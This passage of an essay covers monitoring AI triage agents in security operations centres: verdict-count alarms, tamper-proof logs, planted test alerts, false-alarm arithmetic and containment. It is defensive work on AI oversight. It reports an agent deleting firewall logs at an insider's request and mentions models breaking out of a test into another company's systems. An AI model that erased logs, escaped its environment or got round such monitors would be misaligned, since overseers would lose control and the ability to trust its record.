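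If every alert in the audit is one the agent dismissed, the auditors know its verdict even when that field is deleted. To hide the verdict, the SOC should mix in serious alerts from past incidents, perhaps ten for every hundred dismissals, and remove the agent's risk score and rationale from all of them. The share of these known alerts that the auditors catch also shows how much to trust the rest of their work. The added alerts may also make the auditors more attentive, since Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people find fewer threats when threats are very rare.

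The agent's rationale may still contain a fact that the auditor overlooked, so the auditor could record a verdict, then read the rationale and add a second verdict if they change their mind. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The SOC should keep both verdicts, because the pathologists' corrections were wrong more often than right.

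## From statistical alarm to security incident

A monitor is only useful if it keeps running when the agent breaks, and if somebody acts on its alarms.

### Where the monitor should run

The monitor needs a record of verdicts that the agent can't edit, because a fault that corrupts the agent's verdicts might also corrupt a tally the agent kept itself. The easiest way to create this record is to have the platform that sends alerts to the agent log each verdict as it comes back, and to give the agent's account no permission to change the log. Each entry should include the source severity and the versions of the model and prompt.

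The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends isolating agents so that they have "no write access to logs". In its example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance also recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

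For the same reason, the monitor should run under its own account and on a different machine from the agent. The gap rule and the CUSUM need only arithmetic, so the monitor doesn't need a language model that a supplier could update.

A monitor raises no alarms when it has crashed or when the agent it watches is healthy. To distinguish these cases, the monitor can send a separate system an hourly status report with its current counts and the time of the newest verdict it has read. That system alerts someone if the report doesn't arrive or the newest verdict is old. The verdict's age matters because a monitor that has lost its feed will also count zero high-severity verdicts.

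The SOC should also test that the monitor can raise an alarm. It can replay a normal fortnight from the log with every high-severity verdict after the fifth day relabeled as medium. Under the gap rule from the running example, the alarm should go off 3.45 days after the last remaining high-severity verdict.

### Alarms for silent log sources

SOCs have long checked for missing events, but mostly in the logs that feed their detection tools. Rapid7's *4 Alerts You Need In Case System Events Stop Occurring* (2014) describes an alert that fires when a whole log stops, or when a specific kind of event no longer appears in it. Checking for the absence of a specific event is close to the zero test, which adds a way to calculate the time limit from the event's normal rate.

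Many products use a fixed limit instead. A rule in IBM's QRadar platform fires by default when a device has sent nothing for an hour. Panther, another monitoring platform, waits 24 hours. These limits suit busy sources. The agent in the running example returns about 21 verdicts an hour, so an hour without any would be a clear sign of trouble. But it gives only 2 high-severity verdicts a day, so applying a one-hour limit to those would cause nearly two false alarms a day, and a 24-hour limit about two a week.

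A product can also learn the limit from past data. Palo Alto Networks' *Logs were not collected from a data source* describes a low-severity alert for an "abnormally long" silence, with a training period of 30 days. *Alert 200*, from the security provider Managed Sentinel, describes a similar alert, rated only informational, that fires when a computer's monitoring software has sent no heartbeat (a regular signal that it is running) for an hour. The known false positive is a server that someone has deliberately retired. A SOC that retires an agent or moves its work elsewhere will get the same kind of false alarm unless it also updates the monitor.

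Ordinary detection rules are poorly suited to detecting an absence because they need an event to match. A contributor to *silent log source detection*, a thread on Google Cloud's security forum, explains that such rules have no logic for missing logs. Another suggests a workaround: a rule matches any event from the source, and a separate process checks that the rule has matched at least once.

None of these alarms would go off if a triage agent read all 500 alerts a day and closed every one. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing deployed agents, likewise explains that a heartbeat shows that an agent's host program has reported recently, but judging the agent's actions requires other records. Panther's alarm similarly doesn't go off as long as events arrive, even if a filter then discards all of them. A count of verdicts could reveal that fault, because discarded events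 can't lead to verdicts.

Panther sends only one alert for each period of silence, and marking it as resolved doesn't reset the timer. If the person on duty dismisses that alert by mistake, Panther won't send a reminder. An alarm about a silent agent should repeat until the agent has passed a test.

### Monitoring within a run and across runs

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI system for financial audits to measure what checks of a single run can find and what can be found only by comparing many runs. They generated 120 bundles of ten documents each, such as invoices and bank statements, and inserted one error into each of 100 bundles, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. They ran the system on all 120 bundles and on clean versions of the 100 with errors, for a total of 220 runs.

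The system had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received none. As a result, the system never reported an error, so the researchers instead monitored its processing records, such as how completely it had extracted the fields and how long each stage took.

| Scope of the monitor | What it compares | Findings | What it found |
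|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Documents in one run with a rule or with each other | 10,136, all marginal | The invoice format applied to every document |
| Across runs | One run with the others | 97, of which 23 critical | Runs with unusually incomplete extraction or unusual timing |
| Structural | Documents listed with documents processed | 220, all critical | A mismatch in every run |

Boston and colleagues conclude that a monitor's scope determines what kind of failure it finds and how serious that failure is. The evidence for the claim about the kind of failure is reasonable. The within-run check found the same defect about 46 times in every run, while the cross-run checks fired on only 41% of runs and picked out those that differed from the rest.

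The evidence for the second half is weak, because the researchers had given each check a suggested severity in advance. All 23 critical cross-run findings came from the only cross-run check labeled critical. The other 74 cross-run findings came from a timing check that the paper describes as within-run in its method but counts as cross-run in its results. The structural findings were an accident of the test setup. The simulator included hidden system files in its list of documents, so it listed 20 documents when only ten existed. This error accounts for 220 of the 243 critical findings.

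The 23 remaining findings are probably not all due to chance. The check flagged runs more than two standard deviations below the average of the other runs, which would happen in about 5 of 220 runs if the measurements followed a normal distribution. But there is no evidence that these runs contained a fault worth fixing, and none of the monitors could distinguish runs with inserted errors from clean ones, because the defects affected both in the same way.

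Counting the system's reports would have shown that something was wrong. Even if the system had caught only 5% of the inserted errors, the probability of no reports from 100 faulty bundles would have been 0.6%. The researchers knew how many errors there were, but an ordinary operator would have needed a baseline, which can't come from a system that has never worked.

One of the within-run checks apparently could never have fired. It was meant to flag timings more than three standard deviations above the average of their own run, but no value in a set of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the set's average, so the check produced no findings. A replay test like the one above, with an extreme value inserted, would have exposed this problem before anyone relied on the check.

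### How often an alarm is true

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this for tools that detect attacks. In his example, a small network generates a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. A tool that recognises all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest raises about ten false alarms, so only 66% of its alarms are true. This share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. It falls only to 58% if the tool recognises 70% of the intrusion records, but to about 2% if the tool recognises them all and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000.

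Axelsson argued that if only a small share of alarms were real, the person on duty would learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

The same argument applies to a monitor that watches an agent. Let *A* be the mean time between false alarms, *M* the mean time between real failures, and *d* the share of failures that the monitor detects. In a long period, true alarms occur at a rate of *d*/*M* and false ones at a rate of 1/*A*, so

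share of alarms that are true = *dA* / (*dA* + *M*)

With a false alarm every 500 days and 90% detection, *dA* is 450. The share of true alarms is then 450/700, or 64%, if the agent fails every 250 days, but only 20% if it fails every five years. The table shows the share for the other false-alarm intervals from the running example.

| Mean time between false alarms | Monitor | True alarms if the agent fails every 250 days | True alarms if it fails every five years |
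|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | Gap rule of 3.45 days, clustered verdicts | 13% | 2% |
| 500 days | Gap rule of 3.45 days, independent verdicts | 64% | 20% |
| 2,200 days | CUSUM | 89% | 52% |
| 10,000 days | Gap rule of 4.95 days, independent verdicts | 97% | 83% |

Extending the gap from 3.45 to 4.95 days quadruples the share of true alarms for an agent that rarely fails. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 20% to 21%. Ignoring clusters is the worst mistake in the table, because the SOC would expect 64% of its alarms to be true when only 13% would be.

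The weak point of this calculation is *M*, which hardly any SOC knows. A SOC can estimate it roughly by counting changes to the system. For example, if the supplier updates the model every month and one update in eight breaks something, the agent fails about every 240 days. *M* should include every fault that the alarm ought to reveal, whether in the agent, the logs or the rules, so an alarm caused by lost logs counts as a true alarm.

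### Waking someone or opening a ticket

A SOC can *page* someone, which means calling the person on duty at any hour, or open a ticket for the next working day. Paging is probably worth an hour of someone's weekend, even though four out of five alarms are false. With one agent that fails every five years, an alarm comes only once every 13 months. If it comes on a Friday evening and nobody reads the ticket until Monday morning, a broken agent will close about 1,250 more alerts, including about 5 serious ones. Since the alarm has a 20% chance of being true, waiting until Monday means missing one serious alert on average.

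With 20 agents and a separate monitor for each, the same settings produce an alarm every 20 days, and Axelsson's concern becomes realistic. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal that a user may be a hacker is costly, but ignoring them all makes the detection system useless. The paper instead proposes policies based on waiting time.

The SOC can test a triage agent, which is better than waiting. As soon as the alarm goes off, the software can plant two test alerts. A healthy agent misses both only 0.25% of the time, as calculated earlier. If the chance of a complete failure was 20% after the alarm, two misses raise it to 99%, and the software should page someone. If the agent reports both test alerts, a ticket is usually enough. If it reports only one, the software should run more tests.

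Two successful tests don't rule out a partial failure. If the suspected fault makes the agent miss half of the tests, two successes lower the probability of that fault from 20% to about 6%. At least one test should start as a real action on a test machine, so it also covers the logs and rules.

### From the alarm to containment

The responder should first check the incoming alerts, because their mix alone may explain the absence of high-severity alerts in the output. The next step is to look for recent changes to the rules, model, prompt, severity scale and tools, including any that suppliers have announced. The traces that each cause leaves, described earlier, help narrow the search. Tests planted at several points in the pipeline then show where it fails.

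The agent closes about 21 alerts an hour while the checks are under way. If they will take more than a few hours, it's safer to stop automatic closing before looking for the cause.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives the most detailed published sequence of steps for containing an agent. AWS recommends first capturing the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, because isolation can destroy evidence. The next steps are to revoke the agent's credentials and then notify dependent systems so that they switch to a safe alternative. AWS also warns against merely stopping the program, since someone could restart it with the same permissions.

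AWS wants all of this to happen automatically, within minutes. That makes sense for an agent that might be deleting data or sending it to an attacker. For a triage agent that has stopped reporting high-severity alerts, full isolation based on a count alone would often be a mistake. If only 20% of alarms are true, four out of five isolations would remove a healthy agent and leave analysts with 500 alerts a day, or 83 hours of work at ten minutes each. The SOC should decide based on the planted tests, and it usually needs to remove only the agent's permission to close alerts. The agent can then keep investigating and writing recommendations, which helps find the fault. If someone has found planted text or other signs of an attack on the agent, the SOC should revoke all of the agent's access.

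The safe alternative for a SOC is to route alerts by source severity. In the example from the previous section, 40 of the 500 daily alerts have a high source severity, and these include on average 1.5 of the 2 serious ones. One analyst can review the 40 in just under seven hours. The other 460 go into a queue or to an earlier version of the agent, if the SOC has kept one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to roll back to a known-good version in such cases. A rollback helps only if the new version caused the problem, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model.

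Before the agent gets its permission back, it should pass a longer series of tests. If the SOC requires at least 10 correct verdicts on 12 varied test alerts, an agent with a 95% success rate passes 98% of the time, and one that still misses half passes 2% of the time. AWS recommends that more than one person authorise the restoration and that teams rehearse the whole containment procedure every quarter.

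### Reviewing what the agent closed

Restoring the agent doesn't reopen the alerts it wrongly closed. The SOC has to re-triage every alert the agent has closed since it was last trustworthy, so the detection delay determines the workload. The table assumes 500 alerts a day and ten minutes to triage each.

| Fault and monitor | Delay | Alerts to re-examine | Hours of work | Serious alerts missed |
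|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop, 12 planted tests a day | Up to 6 hours | 125 | 21 | 0.5 |
| Complete stop, gap rule | Up to 3.45 days | 1,725 | 288 | 7 |
| Fall to 0.6 a day, CUSUM | 9 days | 4,500 | 750 | 13 |
| Loss of half, 28-day window | 28 days | 14,000 | 2,333 | 28 |

Nine days of delay therefore leave 4,500 alerts to re-examine, which would take one person about 19 weeks of full-time work. Of these, 360 have a high source severity. If they contain three-quarters of the 13 missed serious alerts, as in the earlier example, the SOC will find 9 or 10 of the 13 in the first 60 hours by reviewing them first. The faulty version of the agent would repeat its mistakes on the other 4,140, so the repaired agent, or preferably a different model, can go through them instead. People can then audit a random sample of the alerts it closes.

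The last trustworthy point is often earlier than the last high-severity verdict, because an agent with a partial fault may have missed several serious alerts before that verdict. If the SOC has found the cause, the best estimate of this point is the time of the change that introduced the fault. Otherwise, a standard estimate is the last day on which the CUSUM stood at zero. It is sensible to go back a few days further than that and stop when a batch of older closures turns up no unusual number of mistakes. If the cause was a gap in the logs, the SOC should wait for the missing records before it reinvestigates the closed alerts, because the new investigations would otherwise lack the same evidence as the old ones.

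If an agent stopped reporting because a password expired, the SOC can record the failure as an operational fault. The failure becomes a security incident if an attacker caused it. If one of the reopened alerts turns out to be a real attack, the SOC has to open a separate incident for it and assume that the intruder has been inside the network for several days.

The record should include the time of the alarm, the estimated start of the fault, its cause, the versions involved, and how many closures were wrong. It should also include false alarms. After a few years, the SOC can then replace its guess for *M* with an estimate based on its own records. The record also shows which days to leave out of the baseline and whether the repair changed the model or prompt. If it did, the SOC has to reset the baseline with the precautions described earlier.

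### What official and industry guidance asks for

Some published guidance asks for baselines of what an agent does, but much of it is general. AWS's guidance is the most specific. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data for each agent, including how often the agent escalates. It also recommends that anomalies in speed or errors trigger an automated investigation, that anomalies in behaviour go to a human reviewer, and that anomalies relevant to security be escalated immediately. A silent triage agent belongs in both of the last two groups, because its behaviour is part of the organisation's security.

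AWS also suggests updating the baseline in weekly rolling windows for agents that change often. A SOC should be careful with this advice, because with a seven-day rolling baseline and no gap before the days under test, a silence in the running example would never trigger an alarm, even at the 1% limit.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends anomaly detection based on "rules or behavioural baselines" and the monitoring of outputs, tool calls and decisions. The American and British agencies, CISA and the National Cyber Security Centre, co-wrote the guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It also advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", a description that is hard to apply to closing security alerts without review.

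In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice. It describes AI agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It recommends continuous monitoring, alerts for anomalous behaviour and a way to halt the agent, but doesn't mention baselines.

RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists gradual degradation among the problems that monitoring should detect, but for the method it refers readers to commercial products and to documents from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST researchers held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). They describe best practices and validated methods as nascent, and list detecting drift as a challenge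 and how often to monitor as an open question.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* focuses more on which agents need monitoring most. It recommends stronger controls when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse, or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. Closing an alert would count as reversible by this measure, since the alert is easy to reopen, but reopening it doesn't undo the extra time an intruder has had.

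AWS, RAND and the Australian agency and its partners give no numerical threshold for raising an alarm. A universal threshold would be of little use because the right one depends on how many serious verdicts an agent normally gives. But guidance writers could ask each organisation to state how often its monitor raises a false alarm and how many serious alerts a broken agent would close before anyone noticed. Each organisation can calculate both from its own records.

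### Forbidding the agent to close serious alerts

A SOC could use a simpler rule and forbid the agent to close serious alerts, as Canale's fixed policy did for rare, severe signals and high risk scores. The rule is easy to explain, works from the first day and doesn't depend on a baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide when it is required.

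The rule is worth having, but it protects only alerts already marked as serious. If it relies on the agent's own severity labels, a faulty agent can avoid it by labelling everything low. If it relies on the source severity, it covers the 40 alerts a day that the detection tools rated highly but misses the remaining 0.5 serious alerts a day among the other 460. Finding those is a large part of the reason for using an agent. The rule also doesn't help when logs go missing and the serious alerts never arrive.

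Taking the 40 severe alerts away from the agent can even slow down the monitor. The agent would then normally give only one high-severity verdict every two days, so a silence would have to last almost 14 days, instead of 3.5, to reach the 0.1% limit. The solution is to let the agent give a verdict on all 500 alerts, including those it isn't allowed to close, and to count every verdict. If analysts judge the 40 severe alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts, they will also identify about 1.5 serious alerts a day, which can test the agent in the same way as planted ones.
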